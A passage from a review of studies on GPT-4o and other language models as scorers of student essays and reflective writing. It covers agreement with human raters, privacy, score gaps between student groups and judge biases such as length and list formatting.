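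The error can also go the other way. Jade and Yartsev (2025), in *ChatGPT for automated grading of short answer questions in mechanical ventilation*, scored 557 answers from a postgraduate medical course in five sessions at temperature 0. They call the model ChatGPT 4o, but the API name they give, "gpt-4-turbo", belongs to an older model. The average of the five sessions had a reliability of 0.93, but it was 1.34 points out of 10 below the human marks and had an ICC of just 0.086 with them.

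The wording of the prompt can introduce a consistent error. In *Comparative Validation of GPT-4o-mini and Teacher Mean Scores for Automated Scoring* (2026), a prompt with examples and step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o mini score more harshly than music teachers in all three runs. Averaging more runs of the same prompt would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

### Keeping reflections private

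The Cleveland team chose a local model because schools may not want to send students' personal writing to an outside company. Reflections often contain other people's private details too. Ramspott and colleagues, for example, asked their veterinary students to describe a situation in which they had felt challenged by a patient, its owner, a fellow student or a teacher. An honest answer might describe a medical error, a family's distress or a conflict with a supervisor, and the people involved probably never agreed to let a company process their story.

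Removing names helps, but a rare illness and the date of a hospital visit may be enough to identify a patient. Rejeleene and colleagues removed identifying details and also kept the essays on the school's own equipment, a MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory. A school can't run GPT-4o on its own equipment, because OpenAI hasn't released the model's weights.

A model small enough to run locally may score less well. Stadler and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a compressed version of Mistral 7B, an older open model, running on a single graphics processor. Mistral's kappa between runs ranged from 0.32 to 0.52, depending on the prompt, and the model occasionally gave scores that weren't on the scale. But with examples and explanations in the prompt, it matched the experts 60% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o did without examples, so a better prompt can make up for some of the difference.

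The local Cleveland application also needs protection because it stores its output for later review. The school has to decide who can read the scores and feedback and how long to keep them.

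## What the larger body of essay-scoring studies shows about GPT-4o

Few studies have tested GPT-4o as a rater of reflective writing, and those are small. Many more have tested language models on ordinary essays, and they give a better idea of how much the results vary and why.

A December 2025 synthesis covers 65 published and unpublished studies, dated January 2022 to August 2025, that compared language models' essay scores with human ones. The reviewers followed PRISMA, a standard set of guidelines for finding, selecting and reporting the studies in a review. The essays were written in English and several other languages by students ranging from elementary school pupils to undergraduates. The studies used many different models, so the results aren't specific to GPT-4o.

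The reviewers found no single typical level of agreement. Many results fell below a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.70 with human scores, a common benchmark for automated scoring, though some studies did better. Results could vary as much within a study as between studies. In one study, weighted kappa ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, the prompt and the set of essays. In another, on assessing reflection, the correlation with human scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.83 depending on the model.

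GPT-4 usually did better than the older GPT-3.5, and agreement tended to be higher when the prompt included a detailed rubric and sample essays. Agreement also tended to be higher on standard research collections than on small sets of classroom writing, so it may be lower for reflections. The reviewers didn't test these patterns statistically, so they draw no firm conclusions about causes.

They also warn against comparing headline figures across studies, because some report a correlation and others a kappa. Computer scientists often publish their best result, while education researchers are more likely to give the full range. Low agreement can come from poor human scoring as well as from a poor model.

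### Two groups of language learners

Two studies of GPT-4o in Turkey had widely different results. In *Automated scoring in the era of artificial intelligence*, Aydın, Kışla and colleagues (2025) used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o to score 590 short texts by adults learning Turkish. Each learner had 20 minutes to write an email of at least 125 words complaining about a tour. GPT-4o received a rubric with six criteria but no scored examples, and scored each text in a separate session through the API.

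The weighted kappa between GPT-4o and the human scores was 0.72. GPT-4o's average score was 6.2 out of 10 and the humans' was 6.1, but the two scores for a text typically differed by about 1.7 points, and for 15% of the texts they differed by about 2.5 points or more.

Aydın and colleagues write that this approaches the agreement expected between two trained people. This can't be checked with their data, because only one person scored each text. Some of the disagreement came from the human raters. Twenty of them shared the work, and about a third of the variation in the gap between GPT-4o's score and the human score depended on which rater had scored the text. If the raters all received a similar mix of texts, some of them were stricter than others.

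Some of the largest gaps between GPT-4o's scores and human scores came from differences in what earned credit. GPT-4o tended to give a zero to texts that didn't fit the task, while human raters gave partial credit. Human raters, unlike GPT-4o, also marked down texts with suspiciously polished passages that seemed to come from the internet.

The scores on individual criteria are less reassuring than the total. GPT-4o's vocabulary scores correlated less with the humans' vocabulary scores (0.52) than with their scores for completing the task (0.56). Its format scores also correlated less with the humans' format scores (0.44) than with their coherence scores (0.51). If a rater judged each criterion separately, its scores should correlate more strongly with human scores for the same criterion than with those for a different one. GPT-4o may have been forming a general impression of each text and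 using it to score every criterion, which would be a serious problem for a teacher who wants to know what a student does well or badly.

*ChatGPT-4o as an automated scoring tool for writing assessment* (Karaçeper and Kıray, 2026) reports a much worse result from a university in Istanbul. The researchers uploaded the rubric and 28 scored essays as examples, then pasted 212 argumentative essays by learners of English into the ChatGPT window over almost two weeks. The weighted kappa was 0.221 between GPT-4o and the average human score, compared with 0.913 between the two human raters.

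Most of the problem was severity. GPT-4o gave an average of 10.3 out of 20, compared with 14.5 from the humans. Quadratic weighted kappa penalizes a gap like this directly, as another way of writing the formula shows:

weighted kappa = 2 × r × SD₁ × SD₂ / (SD₁² + SD₂² + (difference between the averages)²)

Here r is the correlation and the SDs are the two raters' standard deviations. With the published values (r = 0.527, SDs of 3.29 and 2.98, and a difference of 4.21), the formula gives about 0.28, a little above the reported figure. If GPT-4o had been equally harsh with everyone and the researchers had added 4.21 points to each score, the result would have been about 0.52, which is much better but still far below the agreement between the humans.

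GPT-4o was harshest on style, which covered grammar, vocabulary, punctuation and linking words. Its most common style score was 0 out of 4, compared with 2 for the human raters. Karaçeper and Kıray think it counted every mistake, while teachers made allowances for intermediate learners. But it gave 12 points to an off-topic essay that should have received 4 under the rubric, and it corrected the score only when the researchers asked it to check the essay's relevance.

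The two studies used different languages, rubrics and ways of accessing the model, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. Scored examples helped GPT-4o with the Kyushu reflections, but the Istanbul result shows that they don't guarantee good agreement.

### The prompt is part of the rater

*LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning*, presented at a conference in April 2026, describes a different setup for the same type of task. GPT-4o scored middle and high school students' written evaluations of scientific evidence. The researchers built the prompt around the rubric, calibrated the model with sample answers, and used a self-consistency protocol, which generally means running the same item several times and keeping the most common result. Kappa was between 0.731 and 0.754 across three batches, with a person overseeing the work.

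Without context in the prompts or human oversight, kappa fell to −0.051, slightly worse than chance.

Because the researchers made both changes together, we can't tell from the result which one lowered agreement. The lost context probably mattered a great deal. If a student writes, "The second one is weaker because they only asked their friends," a rater who knows that the task compares two surveys can recognize a good point about sampling. Without that information, even an expert would struggle to score the sentence. Oversight could also have mattered. If the person noticed problems during a batch and corrected the model, the kappa of about 0.74 reflects those corrections as well as the model's own scoring.

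An agreement figure for GPT-4o applies to the whole setup that produced it, including the prompt, the examples, the number of runs and any human checks. *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment* (2025) points out that scores also depend on the model's settings. A teacher who moves to a new assignment brings knowledge of the course, the students and the rubric's purpose, while GPT-4o has only its training and whatever the prompt contains. A school that types "grade this out of 5" into ChatGPT is therefore using a different setup from that of a study that reported a kappa of 0.75.

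The full procedure took fewer hours than human scoring, though transcribing the answers used up some of the time saved. The researchers needed no programming.

### Splitting up the variation in scores

Kappa measures how well raters agree on a particular set of texts. Teachers usually want to know something broader, such as whether a student would get a similar result with another assignment and another rater. Generalizability theory addresses this by estimating how much of the variation in scores comes from each source, such as the assignment or the rater.

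*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applies that theory to 120 texts by American students of Chinese, the same texts that appear in the Rasch study by Jiao and colleagues. Thirty students each wrote two stories based on pictures and two email replies for tasks from the AP Chinese exam. Two trained human raters and seven models, including GPT-4o, gave each text an overall score from 0 to 6.

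The parts that affect how students rank are:

| Source of variation | Humans, stories | Models, stories | Humans, emails | Models, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real differences between students | 0.286 | 0.345 | 0.504 | 0.345 |
| Students doing better on some tasks than others | 0.093 | 0.130 | 0.297 | 0.433 |
| Raters favoring some students over others | 0.059 | 0.094 | 0.054 | 0.021 |
| Everything else, such as one rater's reaction to one text | 0.068 | 0.311 | 0.088 | 0.396 |

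The calculation leaves out task difficulty and rater severity, because they don't change the ranking when every student gets the same tasks and raters.

The generalizability coefficient is the share of the remaining variation that comes from real differences between students. Adding tasks or raters shrinks the error parts:

G = student / (student + student-by-task / tasks + student-by-rater / raters + everything else / (tasks × raters))

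For one story scored by one human, this gives:

0.286 / (0.286 + 0.093 + 0.059 + 0.068) ≈ 0.57

For one story scored by one model, it is:

0.345 / (0.345 + 0.130 + 0.094 + 0.311) ≈ 0.39

For a single email, the coefficients are about 0.54 for a human and 0.29 for a model. With two stories, two emails and two raters, they rise to 0.81 for humans and 0.71 for models.

The "everything else" row accounts for most of the difference. Its values are more than four times as large for the models as for the humans on both kinds of task. Two models could agree fairly well about a student overall and still score a particular text quite differently.

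Extra ratings still can't replace extra pieces of writing. Even if an unlimited number of such models scored one email from each student, which would remove the two rater terms, the coefficient would be only 0.345 / (0.345 + 0.433), or about 0.44.

One human and two models were more reliable together than three models, but for the emails, one human and one model did better than one human and two models. A simple average of one human score and two model scores gives the models two-thirds of the weight, so adding a less reliable rater can make the result worse.

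The model figures describe a group of seven models, and it would be wrong to read 0.71 as GPT-4o's reliability. The group included the much older GPT-3.5, and disagreement between a good model and a bad one counts against both. Jiao and colleagues give separate weighted kappas for GPT-4o's overall scores on the same texts:

| Task | Between the two humans | GPT-4o and rater 1 | GPT-4o and rater 2 |
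|---|---|---|---|
| Story, 2021 exam | 0.683 | 0.626 | 0.620 |
| Story, 2022 exam | 0.565 | 0.526 | 0.393 |
| Email, 2021 exam | 0.684 | 0.741 | 0.475 |
| Email, 2022 exam | 0.874 | 0.865 | 0.898 |

On the 2022 email, GPT-4o was as good as a second human. On the 2022 story, its agreement with one of the humans was less than half as high. Both tasks used the same students and scale, and their instructions followed the same pattern. Each figure is imprecise because there were only 30 texts per task, but the range is a good reason not to rely on a result from a single assignment.

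GPT-4o's overall severity was close to neutral in this analysis, but neutral meant the average of twelve raters, ten of them models. Both human raters were more lenient than GPT-4o, one of them much more so.

### A reflection rubric written for a model

Most studies give a model a rubric written for human raters, but a project at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) designed a reflection rubric for a language model to apply. *Developing and Validating a Theory Based & LLM Graded Reflection Assessment Tool* (2026) reports the results, which are for GPT-5 rather than GPT-4o.

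In the 2023–24 academic year, 119 third-year medical students reviewed the feedback on their clinical work and answered short questions about it. The rubric has four items based on Barry Zimmerman's model of self-regulated learning, which describes a repeating cycle in which learners plan, monitor and evaluate their own work. The project team turned this theory into clearly defined elements and refined the prompt over several rounds, with help from a language model.

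The project lead, a second person and GPT-5 then scored a random sample of 55 responses. The table gives the range of weighted kappas across the four items:

| Pair of raters | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 and the project lead | 0.71 to 0.75 |
| Second person and the project lead | 0.56 to 0.87 |
| GPT-5 and the second person | 0.50 to 0.80 |

These are strong results for reflective writing, and the project usefully reports agreement for all three pairs. GPT-5 agreed with the lead about as well as the second person did, and its agreement varied less from item to item.

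The lead isn't a neutral standard, however. If the lead also shaped the rubric and the prompt, GPT-5's instructions reflected the lead's own reading of the criteria, while the second person had to learn that reading some other way. The abstract doesn't indicate whether the team refined the prompt on separate responses. If it used some of the same 55, agreement would probably be lower on new ones. The sample is also so small that changing a few scores could noticeably change a kappa.

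Clear definitions can also narrow what counts as reflection, as they did in South Australia. The UCSF rubric may suit its purpose, since a response to feedback should contain a plan, but a story about a patient's death might show deep reflection without a plan.

### From essays to reflections

The lessons about method from essay-scoring studies apply well to reflections, but the levels of agreement are much less likely to, because most essay rubrics give credit for things a rater can point to on the page.

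On the AP Chinese stories, GPT-4o agreed with the human raters more closely on completing the task than on language use, which requires more judgment. Its weighted kappa, averaged over the four tasks and both raters, was 0.70 for completing the task and 0.44 for language use. The prompt set a score of 3 points for a student who covered only three of the four pictures, however good the language was, and a model can check that almost like a list. The two humans agreed with each other almost as well on language use (0.76) as on completing the task (0.80). Severity explains some of GPT-4o's drop, since GPT-4o gave lower average scores for language use than both humans on every task.

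GPT-4o can rate essays badly even when the criteria are visible in the text, as it did with the Istanbul rubric, which asked for features such as a thesis statement and topic sentences. But when a criterion is visible, a teacher can at least show the model what it missed.

Depth of reflection is harder to identify in a text. A physiotherapy student might write, "I considered the situation from the patient's perspective," and then say nothing about what the patient was facing. Another might mention that the patient looks after his wife until noon and has no time for exercises, without using the word "perspective". The second student has reflected more, but a rater has to infer this from the role of that detail in the story.

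Some essay research comes closer to this kind of judgment. In *Aligning AI and Human Judgment*, Wang, Hathcoat and colleagues (2026) had language models score students' essays on ethical reasoning. Structured prompts made the scores more consistent, especially when they included instructions for the model to verify its own work. This suggests careful prompting can help with scoring reasoning, not only grammar.

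Reading the model's explanations may not solve this. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's reasons for its writing scores were close in meaning to those of human raters. The researchers measured this by converting the explanations into lists of numbers and comparing them. But two explanations can be similar because both use the rubric's vocabulary. For example, "The student considers the patient's perspective" would be a reasonable explanation for either physiotherapy reflection, even though only one of them earns the score.

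## Score gaps between groups of students in tests by ETS

A model can agree well with human raters overall and still score one group of students more harshly, which a single kappa or average won't show. ETS, the American organization that runs the TOEFL and GRE, did one of the largest tests of GPT-4o for such gaps. The test used school essays rather than reflections, and GPT-4o marked Asian American students down more than others. This may be partly because GPT-4o rarely gives high scores to anyone.

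### How an average can hide a gap

The usual measure is the standardized mean difference (SMD), which expresses the gap between two raters' averages relative to how much the scores vary:

SMD = (model's average − human average) / standard deviation of the human scores

An SMD of −0.5 means that the model's average is half a standard deviation below the human one. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) describes a common rule that the SMD should be between −0.15 and 0.15. For separate groups of students, WestEd's *Machines Imitating Humans* gives a stricter limit of 0.10.

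Suppose a model and human raters score 1,000 essays, and the human scores have a standard deviation of 1:

| | Essays | Human average | Model average | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 3.50 | 3.52 | +0.02 |
| Group B | 100 | 3.50 | 3.10 | −0.40 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 3.50 | 3.48 | −0.02 |

The overall standardized mean difference (SMD) is well within the limit. Group B's SMD is four times the stricter limit, but the group is too small to move the average much. Adding a constant to every score wouldn't help, because the gap between the groups would stay the same.

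A difference between two groups' average scores doesn't by itself show that a rater is biased. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* reports that ChatGPT gave Black students lower scores than Asian students. Human raters' averages can also differ between groups, and this may reflect real inequalities in education. The standardized mean difference (SMD) avoids this problem by comparing two raters' scores for the same essays.

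### What a validity argument needs

A validity argument sets out the steps from a piece of writing to a decision about the writer, with evidence for each one. Suppose a medical school wants to use reflection scores to decide which students need a mentor. It would have to show that the rater follows the rubric, that students would get similar scores on another topic, and that low scorers benefit from a mentor. Each of these claims has to hold for every group of students. If second-language writers' scores mostly measure their English, the argument fails for them, even if the overall figures are good.

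*Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, a paper by ETS researchers, compares the evidence needed for human raters, feature-based engines and generative AI. ETS's older feature-based engine, e-rater, measures specific properties of a text, such as grammatical errors, and combines them using weights based on human scores. Researchers can check whether each feature belongs in the score. For instance, if an engine gives higher scores for long words, they can test whether that disadvantages second-language writers.

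Nobody chooses the features that a general-purpose model responds to, and its explanation for a score may not describe what produced the score. It can also score the same text differently on another run. The ETS researchers therefore want more evidence to support scoring with generative AI than with a feature-based engine.

Scores can be unfair even when the features behind them are visible. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, mentions a 2012 study in which e-rater tended to inflate the TOEFL essay scores of students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong. Some of these students may have memorized well-structured paragraphs, which human raters could easily recognize as off-topic.

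The ETS paper's demonstration compares the older GPT-4 with trained raters and e-rater. It has no results for subgroups because the sample was too small. The text gives a total of 1,581 responses, but two of the tables imply 1,172 and 1,261, and the kappas also differ between tables, so it is risky to rank GPT-4 against e-rater.

A rough calculation shows how many students such a test needs. If a model's scores correlate with human scores at 0.70 and have the same spread, the 95% margin of error for a group's SMD is about:

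1.96 × √(2 − 2 × 0.70) / √n ≈ 1.52 / √n

Here n is the number of students in the group. With 60 students, the margin is about 0.20, twice WestEd's limit. Reducing it to 0.10 takes about 230 students from that group alone, but the Islamabad study had 57 essays in total.

### GPT-4o on 13,121 school essays

Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS had enough essays to compare groups. They gave GPT-4o 13,121 argumentative essays by American students in grades 8 to 12. The prompt included the six-point scoring guide that human raters had used, but no scored examples. Neither GPT-4o nor the human raters received information about the students' race or ethnicity. The Hechinger Report published these averages from a June 2024 draft, so later versions may differ:

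| | Human average | GPT-4o average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 3.7 | 2.8 | −0.9 |
| Asian American students | 4.3 | 3.2 | −1.1 |

The difference was also about 0.9 points for white, Black and Hispanic students. Before rounding, Asian American students lost about a quarter of a point more than the others.

The article doesn't give standard deviations, but *Augmenting AI Scoring of Essays with GPT-Generated Responses* (Zhang, Badola and colleagues, 2026) reports values from 0.81 to 1.20 for other topics in the same collection of essays. If the standard deviation were 1, GPT-4o's overall SMD would be about −0.9, six times the usual limit. The extra gap for Asian American students would be about 0.25, which would exceed WestEd's limit even after correcting for GPT-4o's general severity.

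Johnson and Zhang don't know what caused the extra gap. One possibility is that GPT-4o was harsher on strong essays, whoever wrote them. Asian American students had the highest average, and GPT-4o gave only three essays a 6, while the humans gave 732. Suppose GPT-4o followed this formula, which shrinks every score toward the minimum of 1:

GPT-4o's score = 1 + ⅔ × (human score − 1)

The formula would convert a human average of 3.7 to 2.8 and one of 4.3 to 3.2. These results match the published averages, although the formula does not include ethnicity.

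The formula works less well for other groups. According to a reader's comment under the article, GPT-4o's average score was 73% of the human average for Black and Hispanic students and 77% for white students. With a gap of 0.9 points for each group, the human averages would be about 3.3 and 3.9, and the formula predicts gaps of about 0.8 and 1.0 for those averages. GPT-4o may therefore have been slightly harsher on Black and Hispanic students than on white students with the same human scores. These estimates rely on rounded figures, so they are only suggestive. A better test would compare students from different groups whose essays got the same human score.

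*Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025) found smaller gaps. Seven of the eight models it tested, including GPT-4, showed relatively little bias by race or age. The gaps were smallest on arguments and letters. On commentaries and suggestions, some models' error rates differed by up to 5% between groups.

Schools that train their own scoring model may also be able to reduce such gaps. Zhang and colleagues found that adding essays written by GPT-4 or GPT-4o to the training data could help when a group has too few real essays.

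### First language, gender and informal English

In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score 5,592 essays from the same collection, this time with three scored examples in the prompt. In separate sessions, they asked it to guess each writer's gender and whether English was their first language.

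Gender made little difference to GPT-4o's scoring. The model did not guess the student's gender for about 92% of the essays, and its average scoring error was about 0.06 points larger for female students.

First language mattered more. When GPT-4o guessed it correctly, its average error was 0.21 points larger for non-native writers than for native ones. When it guessed wrong or was unsure, the difference nearly disappeared. Yang and colleagues conclude that scoring bias is stronger when the model correctly identifies a student's language background.

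A simpler explanation may be that GPT-4o scores recognizably non-native English less accurately, no matter who wrote it. The non-native writers it identified had probably written such English. The results for distance learning, the topic with the most non-native writers, fit this explanation. When GPT-4o guessed correctly whether a writer was native, its scoring errors were 0.17 points larger for non-native writers. In the other cases, they were 0.25 points larger for native writers, nearly all of whom GPT-4o had mistaken for non-native.

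GPT-4o often made such mistakes. Its guesses about first language were right 75% to 87% of the time, depending on the topic, but on five of the six topics it would have done better by always guessing "native".

The overall gap of 0.21 points is also hard to interpret because two-thirds of the non-native writers, but only 22% of the native ones, wrote about distance learning, the topic on which GPT-4o's errors seem to have been largest. On two other topics, errors were larger for native writers even among correct guesses. Yang and colleagues don't make clear whether the non-native writers' scores were too low or too high. They cite an earlier test in which Yancey and colleagues found no significant bias by gender or first language in GPT-4.

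Studies of younger students also found score gaps between groups. Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, compared GPT-4o and two other language models with PEG, a feature-based engine, on 541 essays from grades 3 and 4. They found that both kinds of system scored essays by English language learners differently from human raters, but that overall gaps were larger for PEG and subtler for the language models. Huang, Palermo and Wilson (2026) tested GPT-4o on 1,768 essays from the same grades. According to the abstract on Measurement Incorporated's *Research & Expertise* page, every system showed some group differences, including a fine-tuned GPT-4o. The company develops PEG and employs some of the researchers.

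A gap between language groups can also reflect real differences in skill. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) used a fine-tuned open model to score 12,100 TOEFL essays by speakers of 11 languages. Within each of three proficiency bands, the model gave higher scores to speakers of European languages than to speakers of East Asian languages. This could be bias, but each band covers a range of ability, so the speakers of European languages may have written better essays.

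An experiment can avoid this problem by changing the style of an essay while keeping its content the same. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 20 short essays in standard academic English and made three altered versions of each. They told two open models to ignore grammar, style and non-standard English, but the altered essays still lost points on a ten-point scale:

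| Change to the essay | LLaMA 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | −0.60 | −0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | −1.35 | −0.90 |
| Informal language | −1.90 | −1.20 |

The same changes had little effect on scores in math and programming, where the models could check whether an answer was correct. GPT-4o might respond differently, and the researchers' imitations of informal and non-native English may not resemble real students' writing. Rewriting an argument in slang can also make it less precise. Still, the results suggest that telling a model to ignore style may not stop style from affecting its scores.

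Even a real bias may apply to only one version of a model. *Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment*, a review of 52 studies of second-language assessment, reports that 14 of the studies identified the model only by a name such as "ChatGPT" or "GPT-4", without a version.

### When the human scores are biased

Human raters have biases too, so a gap between human and GPT-4o scores doesn't show which are wrong. GPT-4o may have been too harsh on Asian American students, or the human raters may have been too generous. The Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* asks whether a machine's approach is wrong just because it differs from that of human raters, and calls for explicit evidence that the human scores are valid.

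Adding more human raters only helps with random errors. ETS researchers have proposed a measure called the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE), which compares a model's scores with the average that each essay would get from an unlimited number of human raters:

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error in predicting that average) / (variance of that average across essays)

PRMSE is 1 for a model that perfectly predicts human raters' average scores and 0 for one that gives every essay the overall mean. Unlike kappa, it doesn't fall just because individual raters are inconsistent. But suppose an essay deserves a 4 and every human rater deducts half a point for non-native phrasing. Their average is 3.5, so repeating the deduction raises a model's PRMSE, and correctly giving the essay a 4 lowers it.

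This is a good reason not to treat the ETS result as proof of bias against Asian Americans. The gap still matters, because switching from human raters to GPT-4o would lower one group's scores more than the others', and a school would have to justify that.

Some tests of bias also don't depend on human scores. If a model changes an essay's score when only the description of the student changes, at least one of the scores is wrong, whatever score the essay deserves. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes such a test by Warr, in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave identical writing different scores depending on the student's race, socioeconomic status and educational background. Jadhav and colleagues' experiment altered the essays themselves, so it is a similar test only if the altered essays are as good as the originals.

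### Why reflections need their own tests

An essay about cell phones in school may reveal little about who wrote it. Warr had to add the student's background to the prompt, but a reflection often includes it. For example, a doctor might write:

> I trained in Lagos, where I would never have questioned a consultant in front of a patient. So I said nothing, and the patient went home without an answer.

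The first sentence reveals the writer's background, but it is also the best evidence of critical reflection because it traces the writer's silence to a habit from medical training. Removing it to prevent bias would also remove the evidence that should earn the score. It might not hide the writer's identity anyway, since *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) cites research showing that language models can infer students' identities from their essays.

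Rubrics such as REFLECT also reward attention to emotions, but cultures differ in their norms about disclosing feelings to a teacher or supervisor. A writer who keeps feelings private may get a low score for reasons that have little to do with how carefully they thought.

Experience with this kind of writing varies too. *‘I feel many of my reflections are forced’* (Emery, Jackson and Mitchell, 2024) analyzed survey comments from 422 doctors who had qualified abroad and were training as general practitioners in the UK, along with interviews with 11 trainees. In an earlier survey, up to 80% of such doctors said they had never done reflection as undergraduates. Some doctors in the 2024 study found it especially hard to write reflections in a second language. Others tailored their entries to the criteria or worried that a lawyer could use an honest account of a mistake against them.

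Emery and colleagues' findings suggest that a brief, guarded reflection can come from inexperience or caution, although they didn't include UK graduates for comparison or directly test norms about disclosing feelings. A supervisor who knows the trainee can ask the trainee why a reflection is guarded, but GPT-4o usually has only the text.

The tests of GPT-4o by race, gender and first language all used school essays, and there seems to be no published test of whether its errors on reflective writing differ between these groups. The South Australian project would suit a first test of GPT-4o mini, because the school has many second-language writers. If the researchers can still link the labeled sentences to students' language backgrounds, they could check whether the model misses more signs of metacognition in one language group's writing than in the other's.

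## How length, layout and AI authorship affect GPT-4o's judgments

The experiment with informal English showed that an essay's style can change its score even when the argument stays the same. Length and layout may have similar effects. The best evidence on GPT-4o comes from tests in which it chose the better of two answers, a different task from scoring one reflection against a rubric.

### Lists, length and changed choices

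Researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University published *Auditing the Judge* on November 24, 2026. They looked for features of a text that affect language models' judgments but not people's. In five public collections of paired answers, they found 1,830 cases where the models' choices differed from unanimous human ones, and used these cases to identify which features had influenced the models' choices. Earlier studies mostly started from a list of known biases.

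The team then measured the strength of each bias on cases where people and models agreed. Suppose both prefer answer A to answer B. If the researchers rewrite B as a list without changing its substance and the model switches to B, the new layout is the likeliest reason. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) gives the average share of choices that changed:

| Feature added to an answer | Choices that changed |
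|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

The article's subheading describes 28.6% as the average for all five features, but that figure is for lists alone. The five average about 16%.

GPT-4o was most sensitive to lists, which changed 39.4% of its choices. Varying the length of answers changed 36.6% of its choices in cases set aside for testing.

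Almost any rewrite would change some choices between close answers. The rates for jargon and narrative structure, about 8%, show roughly how often this happens, and the rate for lists is well above that. But a list can make an answer easier to follow, so some of the changed choices may be reasonable.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found that GPT-4o had almost no preference for longer answers. Its score was −0.04, where 0 means no preference, while Llama and two Gemini models scored between 0.24 and 0.44. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 36.6%. If a change in length makes GPT-4o switch to the longer answer in 20 cases out of 100 and to the shorter one in 17, it has changed 37% of its choices but shows a net preference of only 3 points.

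Layout mattered more in Soumik's tests. The judges mostly preferred formatted text to plain prose, with bias scores from 0.10 to 0.76 depending on the model. Soumik reported scores of 0.76 to 0.92 in an earlier version of the study. The later version uses more pairs and shows each style in both positions, so the size of this bias seems to depend heavily on how researchers test for it.

The Microsoft and Yonsei team also developed a correction that doesn't require retraining the model. A regression estimates how much each feature shifts the model's preference, and the team subtracts that amount. For example, if GPT-4o prefers B, which contains a list, by 0.4 points, and a list usually adds 0.9, the corrected preference is 0.5 points in favor of A. The method corrected about 31.8% of the changes caused by bias. If it worked equally well on GPT-4o's response to lists, about 27 of the 39 choices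 in every 100 that lists change would stay changed.

### From choosing to scoring

A small advantage can decide a close choice between two answers, but it changes a rubric score only if it moves the text across the boundary between two scores. If a model's unrounded estimate for a reflection is 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 3, and it rounds to the nearest whole number, a neater layout that adds 0.2 would leave the score at 2. The same layout would turn a 2.4 into a 3. So the 39.4% doesn't mean that four in ten reflections would get a different score if they were formatted as lists.

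There is less evidence on how surface features affect GPT-4o's rubric scores. In the Istanbul study, GPT-4o was much harsher than teachers on grammar and punctuation, but the rubric included both. No published study seems to have isolated the effect of length on GPT-4o's scores for reflective writing. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024) compared essay scores with length, language errors and readability, but the ChatGPT and Llama models it tested did not include GPT-4o.

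Longer reflections are often deeper, so a correlation between length and score doesn't prove bias. The best of the three physiotherapy reflections, for example, is also the longest. A better test is whether length raises GPT-4o's scores more than human scores. If each extra 100 words goes with 0.2 more points from teachers and 0.5 more from GPT-4o, the model is giving 0.3 points per 100 words that the teachers aren't.

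An experiment can test this more directly. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) includes a prompt that makes an answer longer by adding relevant but redundant phrases and no new information. The first sentence of the physiotherapy report might become:

> At our appointment on Tuesday, I showed Mr K. four knee exercises and gave him the leaflet to take away.

This is still only a report. If GPT-4o's average score over several runs is higher for the padded version, it is rewarding length.

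### The halo effect

A polished text may also get higher scores on criteria unrelated to polish, an example of the halo effect. On REFLECT, for instance, a fluent story might score highly for attention to emotions even if the student barely mentions any.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* that when a model scores one text at a time, a single stylistic cue can raise all the scores at once, because the model doesn't have to judge which of two texts is more accurate or more logical.

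Researchers can look for a halo effect by correlating the scores on different criteria. *Can AI grade your essays?* compares these correlations for teachers and language models, using each model's average scores over ten runs. Some correlation is normal, since students who describe a dilemma well are often good at explaining what it meant. But if a model's scores are much more closely correlated than the teachers', the model may be basing them on the same overall impression.

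This comparison can be misleading because random errors weaken correlations, and averaging ten runs removes much of a model's random error. The usual correction is:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of criterion 1 × reliability of criterion 2)

Suppose teachers' scores on two criteria correlate at 0.45, and each criterion has a reliability of 0.60. A model's scores correlate at 0.72, with reliabilities of 0.95. Corrected for reliability, the correlations are 0.75 for the teachers and 0.76 for the model, so the difference in reliability could explain nearly all of what looks like a much stronger halo in the model. The correction is imperfect because it assumes that a rater's errors on the two criteria are unrelated, and a halo would make them related.

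Comparing a model's scores on each criterion with another rater's is more informative. In the study of Turkish learners, which did this, GPT-4o's vocabulary scores pointed to a possible halo effect.

A researcher could also test whether GPT-4o scores each criterion separately by changing only one thing about a reflection. Adding a sentence about the student's embarrassment, for example, should raise the score for attention to emotions but not the score for describing the dilemma. If both rise, GPT-4o isn't scoring the criteria separately. Using a separate request for each criterion may help, although a polished style could still affect every score.

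### Reflections written by AI

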